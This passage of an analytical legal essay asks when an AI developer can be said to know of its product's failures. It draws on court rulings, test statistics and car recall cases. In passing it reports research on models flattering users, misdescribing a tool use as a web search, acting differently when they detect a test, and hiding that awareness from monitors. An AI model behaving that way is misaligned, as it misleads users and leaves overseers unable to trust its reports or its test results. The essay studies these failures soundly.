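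The U.S. Supreme Court did not equate the two in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The companies had an "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent" relationship with most users, and the plaintiffs did not claim that the companies treated ISIS differently. According to Justia's summary of the case (2023), the plaintiffs also did not allege that anyone had used the platforms to plan the attack. Nor did they identify a duty to cut off customers who used the services for illegal ends. To hold a company liable for failing to act, the Court required a strong showing that the company had both assisted the attack and had a guilty state of mind.

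*Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) went further. Record labels sued Cox, an internet provider, because its subscribers shared music illegally, and a jury awarded the labels $1 billion. Cox had more than general knowledge. According to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), a monitoring company working for Sony had sent Cox over 163,000 notices in about two years, each identifying a suspected subscriber's internet address.

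The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. Justice Thomas wrote that "mere knowledge" that people will use a service to infringe copyright does not prove the required intent (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Supreme Court Sides 9-0 With Cox in Copyright Case*, 2026). A copyright owner must show that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justices Sotomayor and Jackson did not join the majority's reasoning. Sotomayor thought other forms of secondary liability remained possible, according to *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a summary by AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers that had argued for a similar position. The law professor Tyler Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the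 majority seemingly rejected an older test, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability.

These decisions would help a developer most if a user set out to do wrong, for example by asking a chatbot for help with pirating films. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because an internet provider carries what its customers send, while a chatbot writes the answer itself. The decisions are much less relevant to the wrong dose, because the parent did nothing wrong, the error came from the developer's own product, and product liability law already gives the developer duties to its users. *Cox* interprets copyright law and *Taamneh* interprets an anti-terrorism statute, so neither decides what a manufacturer must know before a court can punish it.

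### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. Plaintiffs suing the company might cite such figures as proof of what it knew, so it matters what the figures measure.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania, and around 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. With that many users, the percentages equal about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, though some people may be in both groups.

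These numbers describe the condition of users. They are not failure rates, and they do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis or answered anyone badly. A person who mentions a plan for suicide may get a good reply and a helpline number.

OpenAI separately estimated that an update had cut the rate of replies falling short of the company's standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not publish the rate itself. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 7%, or from 0.2% to 0.07%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant reply a week, a 7% rate would leave 84,000 bad replies a week and a 0.07% rate would leave 840.

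The company did publish scores on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The new model met the company's standards in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% should not be applied to the 1.2 million users, because OpenAI's testers chose cases that were likely to produce bad replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Even a clear count of bad replies would depend on difficult judgements. Clinicians who rated replies in this project agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

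The publication is still evidence that OpenAI had statistical knowledge of a possible harm to a group. The company acknowledged that in rare cases the model may not behave as intended in conversations about suicide, and it knew that a very large number of vulnerable people were using the product. To show more than that, a plaintiff would need evidence of how often the bad replies occurred, what they did to people, or what someone at the company knew about a particular user.

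### When a forecast becomes knowledge about one person

Bertha cannot tell in advance which worker will fall, and a knife maker cannot watch its customers cook. A developer that runs its chatbot on its own computers can often, at least roughly, tell in advance which users will be harmed and watch how they use the product. It can also change the product after people have started using it.

Delay is harder to justify when a developer can change every copy at once. A knife maker cannot alter the knives in people's kitchens, and a car maker has to persuade owners to bring their cars in. The chatbot's developer can replace the chatbot within hours, except for copies that people have downloaded and run themselves. Once it has a tested fix, each further day of delay means about 100 more wrong doses for no good reason. It is entitled to some time for testing, since a change to a learned system can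 cause new errors elsewhere, but three days of tests would still mean about 300 wrong doses unless the chatbot refused such questions in the meantime.

Once the developer has traced the wrong doses to questions that mix pounds and millilitres, about a third of which get wrong answers, it can describe the people at risk, but it still does not know who will ask tomorrow. A description alone cannot be enough for individualized knowledge, because a knife maker could also say that the people its knives injure will mostly be slicing bagels. The level of risk to each person who fits the description matters more.

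Suppose half of the parents who receive a wrong dose follow it, and one in five of their children becomes seriously ill. When a parent types the question, the child's chance of serious illness is about one in 30. If the chatbot gives the wrong dose, the chance rises to one in ten. If the parent then writes that the child has taken the medicine, the chance is one in five. An employee who reads that message knows that a particular child is in danger, but is not practically certain that the child will be harmed. Doing nothing would probably be reckless rather than knowing, but it would still be very hard to excuse, because the risk is concentrated on one child and a warning takes almost no effort. The developer could not say, as the platforms did in *Taamneh*, that it was only a bystander, since its own product had recommended the dose.

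Detecting a person's condition is less reliable than checking a dose. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users who are planning suicide and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 0.15% of users are planning suicide, only about 12% of the people it flags are planning it. A flag is therefore a good reason to respond carefully, but it is far from knowledge that this particular user will come to harm. OpenAI already moves some sensitive conversations to safer models, and it can do this without being sure about any one user.

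Usually no employee is reading the conversation. Suppose the developer installs an automatic check that detects wrong doses, but sets it to record them and let them through. The developer has then decided in advance what will happen each time the check finds a wrong dose on a parent's screen, even though it does not yet know of any particular child and so, on a strict reading, has only statistical knowledge. Eleanor would be in much the same position if she had fitted the digging machine with a sensor for trapped workers and set the machine to keep digging when the sensor detected one. Making that decision before anyone was trapped should not free her from blame.

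## What can test results tell a developer about failures in use?

Before release, most of what a developer knows about its system comes from internal evaluations. The chatbot that overstates doses very probably passed a test of 10,000 conversations without an error, yet it now gives about 100 wrong doses a day. The testers need not have made a mistake, because the test was far too small to show a failure this rare.

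### A clean test of 10,000 conversations

At a failure rate of one in a million, each conversation has a 99.9999% chance of being free of the failure. The chance that 10,000 independent conversations are all free of it is 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%. The test therefore had about a 1% chance of showing a wrong dose. With 100 million conversations a day, at least one wrong dose each day is practically certain.

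Testers don't know the true failure rate and have to infer it from the results. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the largest p at which the chance of seeing no failures is still at least 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures is called the rule of three.

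For 10,000 trials the bound is 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that allows up to 30,000 wrong doses a day. The developer would need 3 million test conversations without a wrong dose to lower the bound to 100 a day, and 300 million, as many as users hold in three days, to lower it to one a day.

The figure of 30,000 is an upper limit, not an estimate, so a plaintiff could not use it to show that the developer expected 30,000 wrong doses. The developer also could not use the clean test to show that the chatbot never overstates doses. But under the *Model Penal Code*, a manager who honestly concluded from the test that the chatbot never overstates doses would not know of the failure mode, however poor the reasoning.

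Developers usually test for many failure modes, which weakens the result further. Suppose 20 failure modes each occur in 3 of every 10,000 conversations. Each has a 5% chance of not appearing in its test, so on average the developer will miss one of the 20. To be 95% confident about all 20 bounds at once, the developer can allow each test a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%. This turns the rule of three into roughly a rule of six, which raises the bound to 60,000 wrong doses a day.

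Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. Suppose a developer compares a new version with the old one on 20 failure modes, and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a change when there is none. If the comparisons are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A court that sees one alarming result from a developer's files should ask how many other comparisons the developer ran.

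### Failures that testers provoke

Testers can also look for a failure they suspect. A third of the answers to questions mixing pounds and millilitres give a wrong dose, but a random sample of 10,000 conversations has only a 3% chance of including even one such question. A tester who suspects the problem and asks 20 of these questions has only about a 1 in 3,300 chance of seeing no wrong dose.

If a chatbot gives one wrong dose in a test, that proves it can make this kind of error but doesn't show how often it will. The tester can measure how often the chatbot gets questions about doses wrong, but needs data from real use to learn how often people ask them.

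AI companies employ "red teams" to search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that finding such a prompt does not by itself show how often the failure occurs.

Even with a fixed prompt, the number of failures a test finds depends heavily on how many replies the tester samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models that their developers had trained to refuse them. When the researchers took one reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they took 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Someone who keeps repeating these requests can therefore get harmful answers to most of them from a model that appeared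 safe when tested once per request.

Small changes in wording can also change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. They estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes less than once in a million attempts. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%. A developer that measures a failure rate with a single wording may badly misjudge the rate for users who word the same request differently.

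Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for simulated workplaces in which AI agents would misbehave, then ran each scenario 20 times per model. They say that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but cannot rank the models. They also advise caution about the rates they report, because they adjusted the scenarios to bring out failures in particular models. A model that behaved well in all 20 runs could still misbehave about 14% of the time.

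### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid unrepresentative questions by testing with real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI's researchers did this for several versions of GPT-5. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team graded real replies in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those from the test.

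OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

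The method was no better overall than simply assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, and these large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about. The team revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before looking at the results.

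OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The wrong dose is rarer than that. The chatbot handles so many messages that a failure just below this limit could still happen nearly 500 times a day.

### Models that can recognise a test

A model may also reply differently when a conversation looks like a test. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness". When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it classified 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It seemed to rely mainly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

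A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently in one, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that adding a note to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias being measured. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features inside its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content. The model then misbehaved more and was less likely to mention that it was being tested. Both results suggest that a model can look safer in a test than it is in use.

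*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or deleted remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of several models. These changes had at most small effects on the models' answers. But a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use a harmless programming style more often in tests. After the researchers removed every detectable mention of testing from one model's reasoning, its use of the style still differed by 7 percentage points between tests and ordinary use. The experiment shows that monitors can miss such behaviour, but because the researchers deliberately trained the models to behave this way, it doesn't show that commercial models do the same.

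Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem unlikely. The effect may also depend on the kind of test a model appears to detect. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as a test of its limits.

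A developer cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is somewhat worse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. The problem is probably smaller for the wrong dose, which is a mistake rather than a broken rule, but a chatbot might still work through a sum more carefully when the question looks like an exam.

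### Forecasting failures that have not appeared

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that a small test would miss in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Their method starts from a prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful reply even if the model never produced it during testing. A test with no failures can therefore still show that some prompts came closer to failure than others.

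The more prompts people send, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The researchers assume, based on extreme value theory, that −ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k) when n is large. They estimate C and k from the ten riskiest prompts in the test, then use the formula to calculate Q(n) for a much larger n.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-10^6 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10^4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then fail about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60, even though the test might have shown no failures.

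The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts, not just the riskiest, underestimated it 72% of the time.

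The worst prompt matters most when a single success would be a disaster. The chatbot's developer would care more about the total risk across all prompts, and forecasts of that total were less accurate. Even with 1,000 test prompts, they were typically off by a factor of about 20. With an error that large, a forecast of 100 wrong doses a day could mean that the actual number is anywhere from 5 to 2,000.

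Such a forecast can still be good enough to act on. If the dose error caused 5 wrong doses a day, the $1 million fix would cost about $550 for each wrong dose prevented in its first year. If it caused 2,000 a day, the fix would cost about $1.40 for each. If the fix is worth making at both prices, the developer can make it without a better forecast.

The method has other limits. Most of the experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence of instructions, although it could give the same instructions in many other words. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, whereas real users may ask new kinds of questions after a release. They never forecast for more than about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, but a day of the chatbot's use involves 10,000 times as many conversations as a test of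 10,000.

Later researchers have found ways to estimate from fewer samples how often a given prompt leads to a failure. Angell and colleagues alter a model so that it misbehaves more often, sample its replies, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful reply, each such reply counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Yang and colleagues used a similar method for events as rare as one in a billion, but on small models and mostly in artificial settings where they could check the answer.

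In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and concentrate their sampling on half-written replies that seem to be heading towards a failure. But Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that such estimators can wrongly return zero for the rarest events or be consistently biased. If a developer reports a failure rate of zero using one of these methods, the result may be due to a flaw in the estimator.

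All of these methods need a description of the failure, so someone has to think of it first. The chatbot's developer could use them to measure wrong doses, but not to discover that doses were the problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, in April 2025, it had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to try too hard to please. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

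Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, the company's standard evaluations generally looked good. A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had told the testers to look for it, and none of the evaluations used for release decisions measured it.

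OpenAI had to decide whether to trust the good metrics or the testers' impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

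A larger test of the same kind would not have helped. Unlike the wrong dose, which is too rare for a small test to catch, sycophancy affected the model's general behaviour, so a small test that measured it might well have been enough. Sycophancy may even have improved the A/B test results, since people often like flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem for the same reason.

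According to OpenAI, the company knew before the release that sycophancy was a general risk and that something about this version bothered some testers. That was a good reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence that anyone knew the update had made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI knew this by Sunday. The company wrote its account after the event, and the testers' original notes could show that they had been more specific.

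### How much each result can prove

None of the results below can establish that a failure is harming a particular user, which takes information about that user's own conversation.

| Result | The most it can show | What the developer still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test | Some failure may exist, as the developer already knew, but any failure the test could detect is probably rarer than about 3/n | Whether a particular failure mode exists |
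| Tester's unease | Some failure probably exists | What the failure mode is |
| Single elicited failure | The failure mode exists | How often it occurs in real use |
| Forecast | The failure rate, within a wide margin | Whether real use will match the forecast |
| Measured rate | The failure rate, if the test resembles real use | Which users are affected |

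## When do failures in the field count as knowledge of a defect?

After a system is released, its developer can learn how it behaves from complaints, crash reports and the system's own logs, as well as from tests. Car recalls have produced the most law on when these reports amount to knowledge, because American car makers must report a safety defect within days of learning about it. The same rules cover driving software, so Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has had to tell the government what it noticed about its software and when.

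### Five working days

Under *49 USC 30118*, a manufacturer must notify the government and owners if it "learns" that a vehicle contains a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. The deadline depends on that decision. Under NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the manufacturer must file a report within five working days of determining that the defect is safety-related. If it thinks the defect is too minor to justify a recall, it can ask for an exemption, but it must say so in a report about the defect.

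NHTSA scores possible defects by how often they occur, how severe they are and how easily someone can detect them, according to the law firm Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA*. But manufacturers start the vast majority of recalls with little or no involvement from the agency, so recalls depend largely on what companies conclude from their own field reports.

### GM's argument that it had not decided

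A company could try to escape the duty by never deciding whether a defect is related to safety. GM made this kind of argument in the X-car case, which the government filed in August 1983, before NHTSA had finished investigating. GM asked the judge to dismiss the main claims, arguing that it did not have to act until NHTSA ordered a recall. It also argued that a manufacturer owes notice only after it has actually determined that a safety defect exists, and that the statute does not require it to make that determination.

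The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments. Judge Jackson held that manufacturers must report known safety defects with or without an order. He added that it would make no sense to let a manufacturer evade the duty by "declining, however innocently, to reach its own conclusion" about whether a defect affects safety. The words "however innocently" mean that the government does not have to prove the company was stalling.

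This ruling concerned a company that knows about a defect but has not decided whether it is dangerous. In a footnote to the 1987 judgment, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia extended the rule to companies that have not worked out whether they have a defect at all, so that the duty also arises if a manufacturer should have determined that its vehicles are defective. But GM won that case because there was no defect, so the footnote did not affect the result. Elsewhere in the opinion, Judge Jackson wrote that "only knowledge on the part of GM" would have created a duty to recall the cars.

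Both opinions come from a trial court, so other judges do not have to follow them. Honigman nevertheless tells car makers that the five days begin when they knew or should have known of the defect. It adds that in practice the five days begin when the company's decision-makers decide that a defect exists, which can be months later.

### Toyota's sticky pedals

Toyota had far more information than it needed to make a decision. In 2014, it admitted misleading the public about two causes of unintended acceleration. A loose or badly fitting floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal, and a plastic part inside some pedals could make them stick when partly pressed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Toyota accepted as accurate, gives a detailed history of what the company knew.

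Reports of sticking pedals first emerged in Europe in 2008 and early 2009, and some described "uncontrolled acceleration". Toyota's engineers preliminarily assessed the problem as a safety-related "defect". The company sent European distributors instructions for replacing the pedals and told its supplier to change the design of new ones.

In August 2009, Toyota received two reports of sticking pedals from the United States, one of which staff in California described as "critical". On 9 September, a worried employee listed 39 warranty claims that might involve the same problem. On 17 September, Toyota reproduced the fault in a pedal from an American car. By then it knew that the failure mode existed, had seen it in customers' cars and understood the cause well enough to have designed a new part. It may not have known the failure rate, but it did not need the rate to see that a sticking accelerator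 is dangerous. If the five working days for reporting began on 17 September, the report was due on 24 September, but Toyota did not file it until 21 January 2010, nearly four months later.

Meanwhile, the company hid the problem. On 28 August, a trapped pedal had caused a crash near San Diego that killed four people, and Toyota agreed to recall eight models because of the floor mats. On 21 October, it cancelled the planned change to American pedals so that NHTSA would not find out about the sticking. Managers gave the instruction orally and told staff not to write anything about it. Toyota then assured the public it had dealt with the "root cause" of unintended acceleration. In early 2010, it said it had learned of sticking pedals in the United States in October 2009 and had acted within about 90 days.

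A manufacturer does not have to tell NHTSA about every design change, but it must report a safety defect that a change is meant to fix. Toyota's managers understood that a repair can be evidence of knowledge. In November 2009, they barred most design improvements related to floor mats on other models, because the authorities might "believe that we have admitted having defective vehicles". Similarly, if the developer of a learned system writes a filter for children's doses, someone there probably knew about wrong doses. A general update that happens to reduce wrong doses is much weaker evidence, because the developer may not have had them in mind.

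Prosecutors charged Toyota with one count of wire fraud and deferred the case for three years. Under the agreement, Toyota paid $1.2 billion and accepted an independent monitor (U.S. Department of Justice, *Toyota Motor Corporation*, 2014). According to the Associated Press (2014), the judge who accepted the agreement urged prosecutors to keep pursuing the individuals responsible.

Toyota was charged with deceiving its customers. Reporting a defect late is a separate violation that carries civil penalties. In February 2010, NHTSA opened a "timeliness query", partly to find out when Toyota had first learned that floor mats might interfere with its pedals. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, Toyota agreed to pay the maximum penalty for each of two violations, one over trapped pedals and one over a steering part. Automotive Fleet (2012) reports that Toyota later paid another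 $17.35 million, then the legal maximum, over the timing of a Lexus recall, without admitting a violation.

*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, puts NHTSA's penalties against Toyota at more than $66 million. Toyota paid about 18 times as much for deceiving customers. A company that has missed the deadline therefore has a strong reason to tell the truth about when it learned of the defect.

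### Fourteen complaints about laptops

Buyers who sue a company for concealing a defect must show that the company knew about the defect when it sold them the product. At the start of the lawsuit, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they make it plausible that the company knew. Buyers who fail at this stage usually never see the company's internal files.

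Cass Wilson and Douglas Kruschen each bought a Hewlett-Packard (HP) laptop in 2004. Wilson's stopped drawing power about two years later, and Kruschen's gave off smoke and flames in 2008. They sued under California's consumer-protection laws, claiming that HP had known since 2002 that the power connection was defective. Judge Duffy (2012), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Wilson v. Hewlett-Packard*, concluded that the lawsuit could not go ahead.

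The plaintiffs collected 14 complaints from other customers. Twelve were undated, and the other two came more than two years after the plaintiffs bought their laptops. The plaintiffs did not say where the customers had complained, so nobody could tell whether HP had received the complaints. The court called the claim that HP had "access to the aggregate information and data" on overheating speculative.

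Duffy contrasted these allegations with stronger ones from other cases. Hyundai's customers alleged that the company had tracked reports of corroded car frames in NHTSA's database since 1999. The buyer of an HP printer that skipped pages pointed out that HP advertised compliance with standards that require repeated scanning tests. Customers had also complained about the printer three months before the purchase. GM's customers alleged that only GM had its dealers' combined data, its pre-release tests and its many customer complaints. The laptop owners said much the same about HP, but GM's customers named the sources of its knowledge more precisely.

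Yamaha's customers also plausibly alleged that the company knew of the defect. They said it had tested its outboard motors before release and had begun receiving many complaints about corrosion in 2001. The trial judge found this insufficient, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Williams v. Yamaha Motor Corp* (2017). The customers still lost because they could not show how the corrosion created an unreasonable safety hazard, as Daniels (2017) reports in *Yamaha Beats Bid To Revive Motor Defect Action At 9th Circ*. The laptop owners had the same difficulty. They said that the connection could fail and that laptops could catch fire, but did not explain how a failed connection led to a fire.

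Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong doses a day, and 1 in every 1,000 people who receive one complains to the developer. The developer then gets about three complaints a month. Some judges doubt that a few complaints can establish knowledge, since by themselves they "merely establish the fact that some consumers were complaining". But a complaint with a transcript contains the wrong dose itself, so three transcripts that arrived before a sale could prove more than fourteen undated reports of burning laptops. If the developer also advertises that it tests medical answers, as HP advertised its printer standards, a plaintiff can argue that the developer probably knew the test results.

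The date of sale is less clear for a chatbot than for a laptop. Someone who bought a laptop in 2004 cannot rely on what the manufacturer learned in 2006. But a monthly chatbot subscriber might argue that each payment is a new purchase, so a complaint in March counts as knowledge at the time of the April payment.

### Warning people who already have the product

A company that learns of a danger only after a sale may still have to warn the buyer, even though it did not deceive them. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* requires a warning when a reasonable seller would give one. The duty applies if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the product poses a substantial risk, if it can identify the people at risk and they are probably unaware of the danger, if it can reach them with a warning they can act on, and if the risk is great enough to justify the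 burden of warning them. Not every state has adopted this duty. Under section 11, a seller generally does not have to recall a product unless the government requires it or the seller has already undertaken to do so.

A chatbot's developer can easily warn the people at risk on screen when a parent asks about a dose. Once the developer has reason to know that the chatbot gives wrong doses, it would struggle to defend failing to warn them. A plaintiff may not need the rule about earlier sales, because the developer produces each new answer itself and can warn the user before giving it.

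### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In late 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA published the company's account as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and most of the fleet was running it by mid-September. With the new software, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes treated itself as an obstruction and moved off.

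Waymo's knowledge could have begun on any of several dates:

| Date in 2025 | What happened | What Waymo had by then |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Field monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on | One example of the failure |
| 25 September | A Waymo car's behaviour led to the first of 12 traffic citations | An outside allegation of a violation, once the citation reached the company |
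| October | Engineers studied a rise in such events, found the cause and wrote a fix | The failure mode and its cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opened an inquiry | Notice that the regulator was concerned about safety |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee ordered an update outside the normal schedule | A decision that the fix should not wait |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall | A formal decision |

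Waymo had a single event on 22 September and established only later that it was the first in a series. Anyone who reviewed the recording would have known that the software could pass a stopped bus, but not that the new release had made this more likely, or why.

NHTSA had even less evidence when it opened its inquiry. According to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency relied on one news report about a car in Atlanta that, also on 22 September, stopped and then drove around the front of a school bus while students were getting off. The date matches Waymo's first known event, but Waymo described a car that slowed down, so these may have been separate incidents. NHTSA concluded that earlier incidents were likely, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. The agency was right to take one event seriously, because every car was running much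 the same software, so a mistake by one was a reason to expect it from others.

Waymo had better data. Its engineers were studying "increased rates" of cars passing stopped buses, which suggests that it had recorded some such events before the new release. A developer that already sees occasional failures has to distinguish a real change from chance variation. If a fleet passes an average of one stopped bus a week, and the events are independent, the chance of four or more in a given week is about 2%. The chance of at least one week this bad in a year is about 63%, so a single bad week is weak evidence of a change. The chance that two particular weeks in a row are both this bad is about 1 in 2,800, so an engineer who sees that should suspect the software.

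The failure rate also depends on what the engineers count. Waymo received its 12 citations over about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles, based on NHTSA's figure for the fleet's mileage. Most of those miles had no school bus in sight. If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, the rate is about 1 citation for every 120 buses. The true failure rate would be higher, since the police do not see every violation.

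### From the fix to the recall

Waymo had probably learned of the defect by the time its engineers identified the behaviour in October. They knew what the cars were doing and why, and had written software to stop it. Under NHTSA's 2016 guidance, a hazard with a known root cause would count as a defect even if no car had yet failed. The filing does not give the day in October, which is a serious gap because the law allows only five working days to report a defect.

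Under the 1983 ruling against GM, a company cannot indefinitely put off deciding whether a defect is related to safety. Waymo could argue that it had not yet decided this by 30 October, but by then a committee considered the problem urgent enough for a special update, and the government was already investigating. If the committee should have decided that day, the report was due on 6 November, one day after the update began to reach the cars.

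Waymo has a reasonable argument for the later date. The committee began a study of the risk on 30 October, and the cars had not hit anyone. The Safety Board then considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on a recall. Deciding in good faith takes time, and Judge Jackson set no limit. It would also be unfortunate if a company delayed a repair because making one started the clock.

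Still, 33 days is a long time to study a question with a fairly obvious answer. Drivers have to wait for a stopped bus because children may step into the road in front of it. Comparing the software with human drivers could help measure the risk, but it could not show that the software was working properly.

The late report did not delay the repair. Waymo owned all 3,067 affected cars, so it had no other owners to notify, and it had updated every car by 17 November. One citation was for an event on 14 November, when the update was still reaching the fleet. But an earlier report would have told the public about the defect while some cars still had it.

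### Two collisions with the same pickup truck

Waymo had gone through a similar process before, after far fewer failures. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was towing a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and touched it. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car did the same. Nobody was hurt. In its filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare".

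Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA four days later and several more times over the following weeks. It updated its cars between 20 December and 12 January. As with the school buses, its Safety Board decided after the repair, on 7 February, to file a recall report.

Waymo reported that 100% of its 444 cars had the defect. When a manufacturer recalls a batch of wheels, this percentage is an estimate of how many are faulty, and a low figure means that most owners have sound wheels. Every copy of a given version of Waymo's software has the same flaw, so the figure will normally be 100%, whether the cars make the mistake daily or once in two years. To judge the danger, NHTSA also needs to know how often the cars encounter the situation and how often they then fail.

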